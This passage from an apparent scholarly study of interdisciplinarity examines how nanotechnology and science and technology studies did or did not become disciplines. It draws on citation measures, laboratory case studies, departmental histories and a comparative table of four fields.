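Several results suggest that materials science is at the centre of nanotechnology. Porter and Youtie placed 63% of the 2008 papers there, although their broad definition of materials science included much of applied physics and physical chemistry. *Diversity and network coherence as indicators of interdisciplinarity* (Rafols and Meyer, 2009) reports that, on a scale from 0 to 1, the official journal category for nanoscience is only 0.035 away from general materials science and 0.19 away from applied physics. By this measure, the nanoscience category nearly duplicates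 general materials science.

### The same papers, integrated and divided

Schummer and Porter and Youtie could both be right, because they measured different things. Suppose that four papers have ten references each:

| Paper | Authors' department | References to chemistry | References to physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemistry | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | Chemistry | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | Physics | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | Physics | 5 | 5 |

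No paper has authors from two departments, so the share of papers with interdisciplinary co-authors is zero. If the similarity between chemistry and physics is 0.2, each paper has an integration score of 1 − (0.25 + 0.25 + 2 × 0.25 × 0.2) = 0.4, the highest possible with these two categories. The two measures also give opposite results if every paper instead pairs a chemist with a physicist but cites only chemistry. The share is then 100% and the integration score is zero.

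Ismael Rafols and Martin Meyer, then at the University of Sussex, found much the same pattern in real laboratories. Their 2006 paper, *Knowledge-sourcing strategies for cross-disciplinarity in bionanotechnology*, covers five Japanese projects on molecular motors, proteins that turn chemical energy into movement inside cells. They interviewed the researchers, classified each team's main discipline, and sorted the references in its most important papers by the methods used in the cited work. One team consisted entirely of cell biologists with medical backgrounds, yet rough estimates put only about 10% of its references in cell biology and about 55% in structural biology.

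The cell biologists had mostly taught themselves the other disciplines' techniques. Another project leader, with a grant of about $10 million, hired about ten researchers, nearly all biophysicists, who had learned different techniques in earlier jobs. Only one of the five projects depended mainly on collaboration between disciplines. The other four had less need for a trading zone, as did the cognitive psychologists who learned to write simulations.

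The exception was a doctoral student in a biochemistry laboratory who was assigned to show that part of an enzyme does not rotate. When his experiments failed, he began to suspect that it does. Biochemists had no technique that could show this, so he approached a biophysics group that could image single molecules. Together they attached a fluorescent filament to the enzyme and watched it turn. Their 1997 paper supported a theory by Paul Boyer, who shared that year's Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

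Subject categories would not have revealed how unusual the rotation paper was. In 2009, Rafols and Meyer gave twelve papers from the five projects a diversity score, calculated much like Porter and Youtie's integration score. The rotation paper scored 0.15, slightly below the average of 0.17, because both groups already drew on biochemistry, biophysics and cell biology. Rafols and Meyer also measured coherence, which is how much the works cited by a paper overlap in their own references. The rotation paper scored 0.024, the lowest of the twelve, against an average of 0.064. It cited two bodies of research that were almost unconnected except through one long review by Boyer. If a paper's references are both diverse and coherent, it probably belongs to an established specialty that spans several categories. Diverse references with low coherence are a better sign that someone is combining separate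 research for the first time.

Rafols and Meyer (2007), in *How cross-disciplinary is bionanotechnology?*, argue that citations measure the exchange of knowledge better than co-authors' departments do. One biophysicist they interviewed had held posts in departments of physics, physiology and metallurgy while always studying molecular motors. Schummer's method, which goes by department, would have assigned him to a new discipline each time. However, the study covers only five projects, which can't represent all of nanotechnology, and Rafols and Meyer chose successful ones, mostly run by keynote speakers at a conference. Collaborations between disciplines may fail more often than others, and a sample of successful projects would not show this.

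They suggest that teams avoid collaboration partly because people from different disciplines have to learn each other's terms and divide the credit. One interviewee said that a young researcher who relies on collaborators ends up "disappearing under someone else's umbrella". British bioinformaticians said something similar about middle authorship.

Rafols offers a reasonable compromise in *Nanotechnology Aggregation or Integration*. After examining research on one molecular motor, he describes nanotechnologies as modules in which knowledge comes together locally, without the whole field converging. Porter and Youtie also concluded that nanotechnology was a collection of fields, and said they did not know whether these were converging. Schummer's evidence seems more relevant to whether a discipline was forming, because a chemist who cites physics still applies for jobs as a chemist.

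### Journals, degrees and departments

Nanotechnology acquired journals easily. *Nanotechnology* started in 1990, followed by *Nano Letters* in 2001, *Nature Nanotechnology* in 2006 and *ACS Nano* in 2007. An older discipline can supply a new field's journals as well as its staff. The American Chemical Society publishes *Nano Letters* and *ACS Nano*, so chemists could publish in prestigious new journals without leaving their own professional society.

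Fewer universities created departments, and two of the best known have since changed their names and structures. The University at Albany, part of the State University of New York (SUNY), opened its College of Nanoscale Science and Engineering in 2004 with large investments from the state and the semiconductor industry. In 2014 SUNY separated the college from Albany and merged it with an institute of technology in Utica to form SUNY Polytechnic Institute. The college returned to Albany in 2023, where the university combined it with its existing engineering college to form the College of Nanotechnology, Science, and Engineering. It now also teaches subjects such as computer science and environmental engineering.

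The University of California, San Diego, opened a Department of NanoEngineering in 2007. The department also took on the university's chemical engineering degrees, and since 2023 it has been called the Aiiso Yufeng Li Family Department of Chemical and Nano Engineering. This change is milder than Albany's because the department still offers nanoengineering degrees and hires its own staff. But the new name includes chemical engineering, which applicants and employers will recognise even if they are unsure what a nanoengineer does.

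The University of Waterloo in Canada has offered an undergraduate degree in nanotechnology engineering since 2005. It draws on the departments of chemistry, chemical engineering, and electrical and computer engineering, so students can earn a degree in nanotechnology from professors who mostly belong to other fields. Cognitive science programmes often work the same way.

### Ethicists and social scientists in the laboratory

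The American programme also tried to create a second trading zone inside the first, between nanotechnologists and researchers who studied the field's ethical and social effects. The philosopher Davis Baird told a Senate committee in May 2003 that ethicists needed to go into laboratories to understand what was possible. The Act of 2003 then called for research on social, ethical and environmental concerns to be part of nanotechnology research. In 2005 NSF funded two Centers for Nanotechnology in Society, at Arizona State University and the University of California, Santa Barbara.

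*Integrating Ethicists and Social Scientists into Cutting Edge Research and Technological Development* (Gorman, Calleja-López and colleagues, 2013) describes several attempts at this. Michael Gorman, a psychologist who helped devise the typology of trading zones, supervised a master's student jointly with a materials scientist named Groves. The three of them wanted a thesis small enough to finish but still relevant to a global problem. They all liked hiking, so Groves proposed that they describe the global problem as a distant mountain and the thesis as a bridge over a stream on the way. Heart disease became the mountain, and hardened arteries became a foothill in front of it.

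The student first planned a tiny platform to hold a blood cell still while researchers studied how it changed shape. That was too much work for a master's thesis, so she tested materials for the platform instead. The team made a small discovery about depositing two metal oxides on a surface, which led to a patent application. Groves told Gorman that without the social goal, he would have given up on the difficult problem much earlier. The hiking terms worked as a very small pidgin because a psychologist and a materials scientist could use them to decide what to do next.

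Gorman did none of the experiments. He acquired some interactional expertise, though he and his colleagues admit it was almost certainly well below that of Collins, who had spent years among gravitational-wave physicists. In a similar project, Erik Fisher, a humanities scholar, worked in an engineering laboratory and asked the researchers about their decisions. His questions led one of them to try a different compound, which increased the yield and left the instruments cleaner.

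Fisher later ran a project that placed researchers in laboratories across 13 countries, including some outside nanotechnology. One of them, the political scientist Shannon Conley, joined a genetics laboratory in Vancouver, whose members feared that she had come to look for misconduct. She gained a little contributory expertise by learning to copy DNA with a standard procedure, the polymerase chain reaction, and this earned her more trust than her knowledge of ethics had. A postdoctoral researcher photographed her result as a model for others, and she taught the procedure to a doctoral student from another laboratory. By the end of her three months there, she was leading a laboratory meeting on responsible innovation.

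These accounts make a good case that outsiders can be useful in a laboratory, but they are less convincing about ethics. Gorman and Conley were describing their own projects, and nobody compared the laboratories with similar ones that had no visitor. The reported benefit in both nanotechnology cases was better science, and neither laboratory is reported to have dropped or redirected a project because of its risks. A scientist who welcomes a visitor for raising the yield might still object if the visitor questioned whether the work should go ahead. Embedded social scientists therefore risk taking on a service role themselves.

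Both centres closed about ten years after they opened, when NSF's funding ended. Few social scientists could build a career on nanotechnology once the money for studying it had gone. Some of what the centres started has lasted, but it is mostly about innovation in general. David Guston, who directed the Arizona State centre, became the founding director of that university's School for the Future of Innovation in Society and helped start the *Journal of Responsible Innovation* in 2014. Fisher's method of working in laboratories has spread to other areas of research. The Arizona State centre had also helped pay for Porter and Youtie's study, so some of the best evidence about whether nanotechnologists were working together came from the social scientists alongside them.

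### Whether dispersal was a success

Chemistry, physics, materials science, biology and engineering have absorbed most of nanotechnology, and this may have been the best outcome available. A student who learns to make nanoparticles while earning a chemistry degree can apply for jobs in any chemistry department, whereas a graduate of a separate nanoscience programme would have had only a handful of departments to apply to. If Abbott is right that disciplines last because of their labour markets, the host disciplines could offer young nanotechnologists more security than a new one could.

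The research also did well without a discipline. Moungi Bawendi, Louis Brus and Alexei Ekimov won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for quantum dots, crystals a few nanometres wide whose colour depends on their size. The messenger RNA vaccines against Covid-19 use fatty nanoparticles to carry the RNA into cells. Chemists, physicists, drug companies and others developed these without agreeing on a common curriculum. The molecular motor projects suggest that this is possible because a good laboratory can often hire or learn the expertise it needs.

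Supporters of the initiative should be careful about claiming credit. Ekimov and Brus discovered quantum dots in the early 1980s, long before the initiative existed, and nobody knows how much of the later work would have happened under other names. There is also a risk of calling every outcome a success, since if a new discipline had formed, its founders would have called that a success too. A fairer test would be whether researchers keep learning from other disciplines when no funder rewards them for it. Porter and Youtie's scores rose until 2008, but budgets were growing then, and scores also rose in most of the other fields they checked.

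Dispersal has some drawbacks. Studying whether nanoparticles are toxic requires chemists to characterise the particles and biologists to test them, and no host discipline is obviously responsible for this work. Shared clean rooms also need a funder who sees nanotechnology, or a successor such as quantum technology, as a whole. The social scientists probably lost the most, because an ethicist's place in the laboratory depended on the programme, while physicists could take their microscopes back to physics departments. On balance, dispersal seems to have been good for most of the scientists and their research, but it worked because they already had strong disciplines to return to.

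### How nanotechnology does on the four tests

In some places, nanotechnology passes the test of having its own degrees. Universities in Albany, San Diego and Waterloo award them, and at San Diego a department with "nano" in its name examines the students. Most people who enter the field still take a degree in a host discipline, perhaps with some optional courses in nanotechnology.

Nanotechnology passes the test of having its own journals and conferences more easily than it passes any other test. Several of the journals are prestigious, and citation databases have had a separate category for them since the 2000s. But the referees are mostly chemists, physicists and materials scientists, and it is doubtful whether their standards differ from those of their own disciplines.

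Nanotechnology has few jobs of its own. Universities, national laboratories and chip companies employ many people to work on it, but they usually advertise for a chemist, a physicist or an engineer, and members of those disciplines choose among the applicants. Shared facilities offer some long-term jobs running the machines, as core facilities do in bioinformatics.

Nanotechnology also lacks an agreed core curriculum. Albany built its programme around making computer chips, San Diego teaches nanoengineering alongside chemical engineering, and Waterloo combines chemistry with electronics. All three teach how materials behave at very small scales and how to measure them, but physics and materials science students learn much of that too.

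## Science and technology studies, a field without an instrument

Science and technology studies (STS) examines how people produce scientific knowledge and technology, and how these affect the rest of society. Sociologists, historians, philosophers and some natural scientists began it in the 1960s. They had nothing like a sequence database or a scanning microscope, and their funding was tiny compared with nanotechnology's. Yet a few universities have STS departments that train doctoral students and hire their own staff. If a new discipline needs a shared instrument, STS must have had a substitute. The most likely substitutes are a common way of doing research and a small set of books that everyone in the field read.

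### Two reasons to study science

Until the 1960s, sociologists rarely studied the content of science. Robert Merton of Columbia University studied the norms he thought made science work, such as sharing results and judging a claim without regard to who made it. He did not try to explain why physicists accepted one theory over another. Most people assumed the evidence explained that, which left sociologists to explain the cases where scientists had gone wrong.

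Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) made this position harder to defend, although Kuhn saw himself as a historian of scientific ideas. If evidence alone does not settle which theory a scientific community accepts, something about the community must help settle it. Philosophers had formulated this problem, historians knew the records of past disputes, sociologists had theories about how groups come to agree, and people with scientific training could follow the technical arguments.

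The Science Studies Unit at the University of Edinburgh combined these skills. David Edge, a former radio astronomer, founded it in 1966. His colleagues included Barry Barnes, who had trained as a chemist, and David Bloor, who had studied mathematics and psychology. According to Martin, Nightingale and Yegros-Yegros (2011), in *Science and Technology Studies*, the unit was one of several British schemes for teaching scientists about social problems, but it became better known for its research.

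Bloor set out four rules for studying scientists' beliefs in 1976 and called them the strong programme. He argued that sociologists should look for the causes of these beliefs, study successful and failed science alike, explain both by the same kinds of cause, and apply these rules to sociology itself. The third rule, symmetry, was the most controversial. Under this rule, if professional rivalry helps explain why scientists once accepted a theory we now reject, sociologists should look for similar causes for the acceptance of the current theory.

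American STS started from politics. In 1969, during protests over the Vietnam War and pollution, three scientists and a philosopher founded the Program on Science, Technology and Society at Cornell University. Its chief architect, the chemist Franklin Long, wanted nuclear disarmament. Sheila Jasanoff, a linguist and lawyer who joined the programme in 1978, recalls in *The Floating Ampersand* (2016) that social scientists at first took no interest in it. The founders hired Dorothy Nelkin, who had never studied for a doctorate, to investigate problems they had little time for themselves.

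Nelkin soon had a speciality of her own, the study of public disputes, although this arrangement looks like a service role. Her first collection, from 1979, covered nuclear waste, air bags, a toxic chemical in workplaces, research on fetuses and the teaching of creationism. Only the last was about science rather than technology. STS so came to stand for both "science and technology studies" and "science, technology, and society". *ST(&)S*, an interview (Pickersgill and Jasanoff, 2018), links the first name mainly with Europe and the second with the United States.

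The two groups had little need for each other's problems to be solved. Cornell's physicists didn't need a theory of why people believe in electrons to argue for arms control, and Bloor could develop such a theory without an opinion on air bags. Both rejected the idea that science is insulated from the rest of society, but this was a weaker bond than common stakes, because either group could have left and lost little.

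### What a case study does

Researchers in both traditions wrote case studies, close accounts of how particular scientists reached a conclusion or how a technical dispute ended. Collins's early work on gravitational waves is an example. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber announced that heavy aluminium bars in his laboratory had picked up gravitational waves, but other physicists who built similar detectors found none.

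Normally, a failure to repeat a result counts against it, but Weber could reply that the other detectors were not good enough. The obvious way to test a detector is to see whether it finds gravitational waves. That works only if we already know there are waves strong enough to find, which is what the detectors were supposed to establish. Collins called this circle the experimenter's regress.

Physicists did escape from the circle, and by the mid-1970s nearly all of them rejected Weber's claim. Collins concluded from interviews that the experiments alone could not have settled the question, and that physicists also relied on their opinions of the people involved. The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin replied that they had better reasons, including tests with artificial signals and an error in Weber's computer program. Franklin's reply seems strong on this episode. But to make it he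 had to argue about the same laboratory details as Collins, and getting people to do that was roughly the aim of the case study.

People from several disciplines could use the method. The historians Steven Shapin and Simon Schaffer applied it to Robert Boyle's air-pump experiments of the 1660s, Latour and Woolgar to a biology laboratory in California, and the anthropologist Sharon Traweek to particle physicists at Stanford. They could follow the rule of symmetry without agreeing on what it meant. A historian might treat it as a precaution against hindsight, while a relativist might think it followed from the lack of any neutral standard of truth. Users of Monte Carlo had disagreed about their method in much the same way.

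A case study is not a shared instrument by the definition used here, because each group could produce one without the others. A historian with access to an archive can write one alone, and anthropologists had done fieldwork for decades before STS existed. The method helped the groups read and criticise one another's work, but it did not make them depend on one another as the biologists and programmers who worked on GenBank did.

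### How many people cited the same books

A common set of texts could also have held the field together, by giving newcomers the same starting point. Martin and colleagues looked for such texts in five handbooks published between 1977 and 2007, assuming that the experts who write handbook chapters know which works matter. The 136 chapters contained 12,354 references to about 9,800 different works.

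A recent book has had fewer chances to appear in these references than an old one. Martin and colleagues therefore gave each work a score:

*J* = 100 × *A* / *E*

Here *A* is the number of chapters that cited the work, and *E* is the number that could have, counting only handbooks that came out at least a year after it. The published scores and the number of chapters in each handbook let us work out both numbers for some of the leading works:

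| Work | Chapters that could have cited it | Chapters that did | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latour, *Science in Action* (1987) | 121 | 29 | 24 |
| Latour and Woolgar, *Laboratory Life* (1979) | 121 | 23 | 19 |
| Kuhn, *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) | 136 | 23 | 16.9 |
| Jasanoff, *The Fifth Branch* (1990) | 100 | 15 | 15 |

Kuhn's book and *Laboratory Life* were each cited in 23 chapters. Kuhn's book has a lower score because the first handbook's 15 chapters could have cited it but not *Laboratory Life*. Martin and colleagues kept the 155 works that scored at least 3.3, or about one citation per 30 chapters. Of the top 20, 17 were books, and about three quarters were mainly sociology of science.

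Martin and colleagues conclude that there is "a fair degree of consensus" about the most important contributions, but their figures seem to support a weaker claim. Any cut-off would have produced a list, and handbook authors cited about 95% of the works only once or twice. Even *Science in Action* is cited in only a quarter of the chapters that could have cited it.

Part of the reason is that two of the five handbooks covered quantitative research, where Latour's work was less useful. If none of their chapters cited *Science in Action*, then 29 of the 66 chapters in the general handbooks did, so the field's most popular book was cited in at most 44% of them. People also read books they do not cite, so the share who had read it may be much higher. Still, researchers evidently did not need any one text to write an authoritative review of an STS topic.

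The list also ends in 2007. A fourth edition of the general handbook followed in 2017, with new chapters such as *The Social and Epistemic Organization of Scientific Work* (Hackett, Parker and colleagues, 2017). Not everyone in the field wants a canon. Jasanoff (2012), reflecting on two of the field's milestone works, asked what STS gains and loses by choosing a few books from the many that shaped it.

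### The database that divided the field

Martin and colleagues also sorted the 155 works by features such as who cited them and which words appeared in their titles. The works divided most naturally into a group of 127, mostly about the sociology of science, and a group of 28 that measured science by counting publications, citations and patents. When they forced a further division, the larger group split into 89 works on science and 38 on technology and politics. This second split resembles the division between Edinburgh and Cornell, but it was less distinct than the first.

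Researchers who studied science by counting did share an instrument, the Science Citation Index, a database of which papers cite which others. Eugene Garfield's company, the Institute for Scientific Information, developed it in the early 1960s, and few university departments could have paid for anything like it. In the 1960s and 1970s, prominent sociologists used citation data alongside interviews and case studies. Jonathan and Stephen Cole, for example, found that citations partly reflect an old boys' network. Derek de Solla Price, a historian who pioneered the measurement of science, co-edited the field's first handbook in 1977.

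Then the quantitative researchers formed their own field, scientometrics. Its main journal began in 1978, and regular conferences at Leiden followed ten years later. The 1995 general handbook of STS had no chapter by a scientometric researcher. The University of Amsterdam's Science Dynamics department, which housed several kinds of STS, dissolved at the end of 1999 because its subgroups had little left to discuss with one another.

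The other STS researchers had reasons to let the citation analysts leave. They wanted to know how scientists reach a conclusion, and citation counts cover only what scientists have already published. They also complained that nobody had a good theory of what a citation means. Some didn't need the citation database for their work, such as a historian reading Boyle's letters.

A shared instrument can therefore divide a field when only some of its members need it. The researchers who kept using the database moved closer to information science and innovation studies, while those who didn't use it built STS departments.

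### A department that scientists supported

The researchers who stayed in STS had started their own institutions early. Edge co-founded a journal in 1971, now called *Social Studies of Science*. The Society for Social Studies of Science (4S) dates from 1975, and its European counterpart from 1981. Departments took longer, and Cornell's history explains some of the difficulty.

In 1987 Cornell gave Jasanoff tenure through a specially arranged review, because she had no department to judge her. Four years later it merged its STS programme with one in the history and philosophy of science and technology to form a Department of Science and Technology Studies. In *The Road to STS*, Jasanoff writes that this was possible because NSF awarded Cornell a large grant to train graduate students in the social study of the life sciences, and because the university's most senior administrators were scientists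 who never seemed to doubt that such work was important.

Cornell's sociologists were less helpful. The chair of the sociology department took part in a search for a senior STS professor in 1989. When that search failed, the department withdrew from the next one, in which Cornell hired Trevor Pinch. The department then declined to give Pinch a joint appointment, and changed its mind only many years later. Either discipline can block a position shared between two, but once STS had its own department, Cornell could employ Pinch without the sociologists' approval.

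NSF gave only two other grants of this kind in the early 1990s, to the University of California, San Diego, and the University of Minnesota. At San Diego, doctoral students in science studies still earn their degrees in host disciplines such as history or sociology. The grant alone did not produce a department there, and sympathetic scientists may be why Cornell got one. NSF continued to fund the field under several headings, and between 1993 and 2003 Jasanoff held grants from three differently named programmes, including one for ethics and values.

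Some of Cornell's historians and philosophers did not want to merge into a field they considered too political. The compromise was to call the department "S&TS" and to print a large grey ampersand behind the letters in its logo. Jasanoff recalls that everyone tacitly accepted that their subject united them more than their methods did. Her recollection counts against the idea that a common method took the place of an instrument, at least in one of the field's leading departments.

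### Whether STS is a field of its own

Jasanoff (2010), in *A Field of Its Own*, argues that STS is more than a crossing point between older disciplines. She says it grew from two lines of research, one on how science and technology work and the other on their effects and control. She has compared ordinary interdisciplinary work to an interstate highway connecting places already on the map, and STS to charting the high seas. Its researchers study questions that no host discipline has made its own, and the field trains people to answer them. On this view, STS has most of what makes a discipline and mainly lacks recognition from universities.

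Jasanoff's *STS and Interdisciplinarity* calls the field "a recognized discipline in the social sciences" and mentions that a major encyclopedia of those sciences included it for the first time in 2001. By 2016 her claim was more modest. She called STS a discipline because it lets people interpret the world differently, but added that it was still an amalgam of two lines of inquiry. This is good evidence that STS has its own ideas, but it doesn't show who hires the field's graduates, which Abbott would ask.

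Jasanoff notes that people with STS doctorates find jobs in many fields, which she presents as a sign of the field's breadth. But this also supports the opposing view, that STS is a meeting place for people whom sociology, history and anthropology still employ. A sociology department that hires an STS graduate will want publications that sociologists respect. Martin and colleagues similarly call STS "more a federation rather than a common discipline" and describe its schools as tribes, each with its own language.

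They blame this partly on a shortage of people who both made major intellectual contributions and built institutions. Edge founded a research unit and a journal but wrote none of the 155 core works, and Price died in 1983. This seems unfair to Jasanoff, who ranks eighth among the most influential authors by their own measure, chaired Cornell's department for seven years and edited a handbook. They also suggest that people who spend their careers questioning authority will find it hard to agree on a hierarchy of their own. That is speculative, though it would help explain why the schools kept arguing.

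Between 2003 and 2008, researchers in the history and philosophy of science were almost 45 times as likely as the average researcher to cite the core works of STS, and sociologists were almost 25 times as likely. This could be because STS influenced these disciplines or because its members kept publishing in them.

Jasanoff's career illustrates STS's lack of recognition. She moved to Harvard in 1998 and founded an STS programme there in 2002, but Harvard has no STS department, and her main appointment is in its school of government. She is probably right that STS scholars ask questions no other discipline would. But even if recognition is all that STS lacks, it lacks what Abbott considers essential, because universities recognise a discipline mainly by creating departments and lasting posts.

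### The quarrel over who counts as an expert

A dispute that began in 2002 tested whether the field at least agreed on its aims. Its background was sociologist Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England. In 1986 rain carried radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto their hills, and the government restricted sales of their sheep. Officials expected the restrictions to last a few weeks. Their scientists had assumed that clay in the soil would trap the caesium, but the hills were peaty and the grass kept taking it up. The scientists mostly ignored the farmers, who knew how their sheep grazed and saw faults in the field trials.

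Many STS researchers took such cases to mean that the public should have more say in technical decisions. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), Collins and Evans asked how far that say should extend. During the first wave, sociologists had left technical decisions to scientists. The second wave, which began at Edinburgh and elsewhere, had shown that scientists have no special access to the truth. But if nobody has such access, it is hard to say why a virologist's opinion of a vaccine should count for more than a celebrity's.

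"The Third Wave of Science Studies" proposed studying expertise instead of truth. Sociologists may be unable to say which party to a live dispute is right, but they can find out who has contributory expertise, from years of doing the work, or interactional expertise, from years of talking to those who do. On this view, the Cumbrian farmers deserved a hearing as experts on hill sheep, not as members of the public. People with either kind of expertise would answer the technical part of a question, and everyone would have a say in the political part.

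Jasanoff and Wynne published replies in 2003. Jasanoff argued that democracies consult citizens for their knowledge, but also to hold experts to account and to help decide which questions experts should answer. She added that sociologists cannot determine beforehand who is an expert, because courts and governments take part in that decision. Wynne objected that Collins and Evans took the technical question as given, when the public often disputes the question itself. For example, people who are asked how likely a nuclear power station is to fail may want to know why anyone needs it.

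Collins and Evans could answer that the need for a power station belongs to the political part. That answer depends on whether anyone can separate the political part from the technical part before the argument starts. This seems possible when the question is whether a vaccine causes autism, because nearly everyone agrees on what would count as an answer. It is much harder when the question is whether a new crop is safe, because somebody must first choose which harms to count and over how many years. The third wave therefore looks most useful for narrow factual disputes, and its critics have a stronger case when the question is broad.

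Collins later described the reception of his and Evans's article in the foreword to *The Third Wave in Science and Technology Studies* (Caudill, Conley and colleagues, 2019). They had expected polite interest, but critics accused them of bringing back rule by experts, reviewers rejected their papers and grant applications, and the group discussed giving up the line of research. The article nevertheless became the second most cited in the journal's history. This is one side's account, but it suggests that STS researchers could reward or punish one another, as members of a discipline do. They disagreed about whether their field should help people decide whom to trust or keep asking who gets to decide.

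### The science wars

By then, STS had been through a worse quarrel with scientists. In *Higher Superstition* (1994), the biologist Paul Gross and the mathematician Norman Levitt accused humanities scholars and sociologists of attacking science without understanding it. Two years later the physicist Alan Sokal published an article in *Social Text* claiming, in fashionable language, that physical reality is a social construct. He then announced that it was a parody. *Social Text* was a cultural studies journal that did not then use outside referees, so the hoax was poor evidence about the standards of STS.

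The critics had a better point about how some STS researchers wrote. Saying that scientists "construct" a fact can mean that they have to work hard to establish it, which is true and sometimes surprising. It can also mean that nothing outside the laboratory limits their conclusions, which very few scientists would accept. Researchers who switched between the two meanings could sound radical and then, when challenged, claim they had meant the first.

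Martin and colleagues report that the hoax severely damaged the field's reputation. Some people blamed STS when the United States abandoned the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator, in 1993. Martin and colleagues consider STS a convenient scapegoat because, judging by citation data, few of its works had much influence outside the field.

The hostility also affected some appointments. In the early 1990s the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton considered appointing Latour but dropped the idea after mathematicians and scientists there objected. In 1997 it also turned down Norton Wise, a physicist who had become a historian of science. These are only two decisions at one unusual institution, but they suggest why it helped to have an STS department, whose appointments scientists elsewhere in a university could not so easily veto. Independence could not make scientists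 listen, however, and Jasanoff wrote in *Coming of Age in Science and Technology Studies* that the field had to restore its credibility among them before it could play a larger part in education and policy.

### What policymakers could use

Symmetry made it difficult for STS researchers to give advice. A researcher who explains both sides of a dispute using the same kinds of causes has no obvious way to tell a minister which side is right. The philosopher John Dupré objected that if interests and prejudices explain every scientific belief, nobody can criticise a particular belief for resting on prejudice instead of fact. In 2004 Latour worried that people who denied climate change were using arguments like those of his own field.

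STS also lost influence when it split from scientometrics. Martin and colleagues think the core work with the greatest effect on American science policy in the 1990s was probably a 1997 article by Francis Narin and two colleagues. The article used citations in patents to show how much American technology drew on publicly funded science, which gave officials a number they could use to defend a budget. By then, scientometrics had its own journal and conferences.

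Much of the other advice on science policy came from innovation studies, which examines how firms and countries develop new technology. Williams (2019) describes how researchers with strongly overlapping interests clustered around two fields, innovation studies and STS, that had different ideas about knowledge. The exchange between them was lopsided. Only three journals cited the core STS works more often than *Research Policy*, the main journal of innovation studies, did. No STS journal was among the 20 that most often cited the core works of innovation studies.

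STS can explain why official advice fails to persuade people. In an interview reported by Iqbal (2022) in *Fifteen Questions*, Jasanoff said that disputes over facts are often really about the honesty and credibility of the body that finds them. If so, a health agency that people distrust will gain little by repeating its figures, and may do better to explain how it chose its advisers. This advice is useful, but the agency still needs someone else to check the figures.

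Courts have been reluctant to treat STS researchers as experts on the practices they study. Simon Cole, who has studied fingerprint identification, testified for defendants in criminal trials, and opponents called him a junk scientist because he had never worked as an examiner. Collins and Evans think he should be able to reply that he has interactional expertise, which is enough in a forum where people work by talking. His case is a good argument for an outside view, since examiners have an interest in defending their own methods. In 2009 a committee of the US National Research Council also rejected claims that fingerprint identification is error-free.

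American public funding has become less secure. In April 2025 NSF began to cancel grants that no longer matched its priorities, including research on misinformation. Within weeks it had cancelled more than a thousand grants across many fields. The White House then proposed to cut the agency's 2026 budget by more than half, although Congress restored most of the money. STS is more exposed to such changes than history or sociology, whose departments can rely on teaching large numbers of undergraduates. An STS programme without a department may have little other support when a training grant ends.

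### Degrees, journals, jobs and a curriculum

STS passes the test of having its own degrees, but only at a few universities. Cornell, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and Virginia Tech award doctorates in STS, and STS researchers examine the students. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology offers a doctorate that combines STS with history and anthropology. Many other universities offer only an undergraduate major or a certificate that students add to a degree in a host discipline.

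Science and technology studies easily passes the test of having its own journals and conferences. Its researchers have refereed one another's work since the early 1970s, and Collins and Evans's trouble with reviewers suggests that they apply their own standards. Outsiders find the field harder to classify. The citation database Web of Science listed one of its two leading journals, *Social Studies of Science*, under history and philosophy of science, and the other, *Science, Technology & Human Values*, under social issues.

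The field only partly passes the test of having its own jobs. Cornell and the few other universities with STS departments can hire and promote an STS researcher without asking a sociologist. Most graduates also have to look for jobs outside these departments, where a host discipline or a professional school decides whether to promote them. There are probably too few STS departments to provide the national labour market that Abbott describes.

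STS comes closer to having a core curriculum than nanotechnology or cognitive science does, but it does not clearly pass this test either. Cornell's staff designed a core curriculum for their doctoral students, and teachers elsewhere can start from the handbooks. Many students will study Kuhn, Latour and the strong programme. But a degree programme that grew out of political disputes over technology can reasonably focus on regulation and law, while one in the Edinburgh tradition can focus on laboratories and the history of experiments.

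## Which conditions separate the four cases

All four fields have their own journals, but none passes all four tests for a discipline. They differ mainly in who hires their members and in how much their degree programmes have in common. Bioinformatics has come closest to being a discipline. STS is probably next, although it never had an instrument that everyone in the field needed. Host disciplines have absorbed much of cognitive science and most of nanotechnology.

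### The cases side by side

| | Bioinformatics | Cognitive science | Nanotechnology | STS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared instrument** | Yes: sequence databases | Weak: simulations, which psychologists learned to write | Yes, for about a decade: new microscopes | No |
| **Hybrid positions** | Partly: posts and fellowships, but a host often judged the holder | Partly: temporary fellowships | Few: team grants instead | Few |
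| **Common stakes** | Yes, though stronger for biologists | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| **Own degrees** | Pass | Pass for bachelor's degrees, barely for doctorates | In a few places | At a few universities |
| **Own journals and conferences** | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| **Own jobs** | Partly | Mostly fail | Mostly fail | Partly |
| **Agreed core curriculum** | Partly | Fail | Fail | Partly |
| **First sustained exchange** | 1965 | 1955 | 1981 | 1966 |
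| **First journal** | 1985 (20 years) | 1977 (22 years) | 1990 (9 years) | 1971 (5 years) |
| **First society** | 1997 (32 years) | 1979 (24 years) | No general one | 1975 (9 years) |
| **First doctoral programmes** | Late 1990s (over 30 years) | 1980s (about 30 years) | Early 2000s (about 20 years) | 1980s (about 20 years) |

Several entries are judgement calls. Nanotechnology gets a "weak" for common stakes because physicists and biologists needed the same microscopes for different purposes. The physicists wanted to understand silicon surfaces, while the biologists wanted pictures of proteins. The dates of the doctoral programmes are approximate, since universities often let students specialise in a field years before they put its name on a degree. Nanotechnology has no general society like those of the other three fields. The engineers' association IEEE set up a Nanotechnology Council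 in 2002, but its members are other IEEE societies.

The intervals are even less certain, because they depend on when we think the exchange began. Bioinformatics took 20 years to get a journal if we start from Dayhoff's printed atlas, but only five if we start from EMBL's Data Library. Still, STS had a journal and a society within a decade, on very little money. Starting a journal takes a few editors and a willing publisher, whereas a doctoral programme needs a university to commit salaries for years. A field can therefore have a journal and a society decades before it has jobs of its own.

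### No condition fits all four

None of the four fields passes all four tests, so a more useful comparison is between bioinformatics and STS, where members of the field control at least some of the lasting jobs, and cognitive science and nanotechnology, where they mostly do not. The difference is not large. San Diego's cognitive science department can hire and promote people just as Cornell's STS department can, and someone who gave less weight to the curriculum might rank cognitive science and STS equally.

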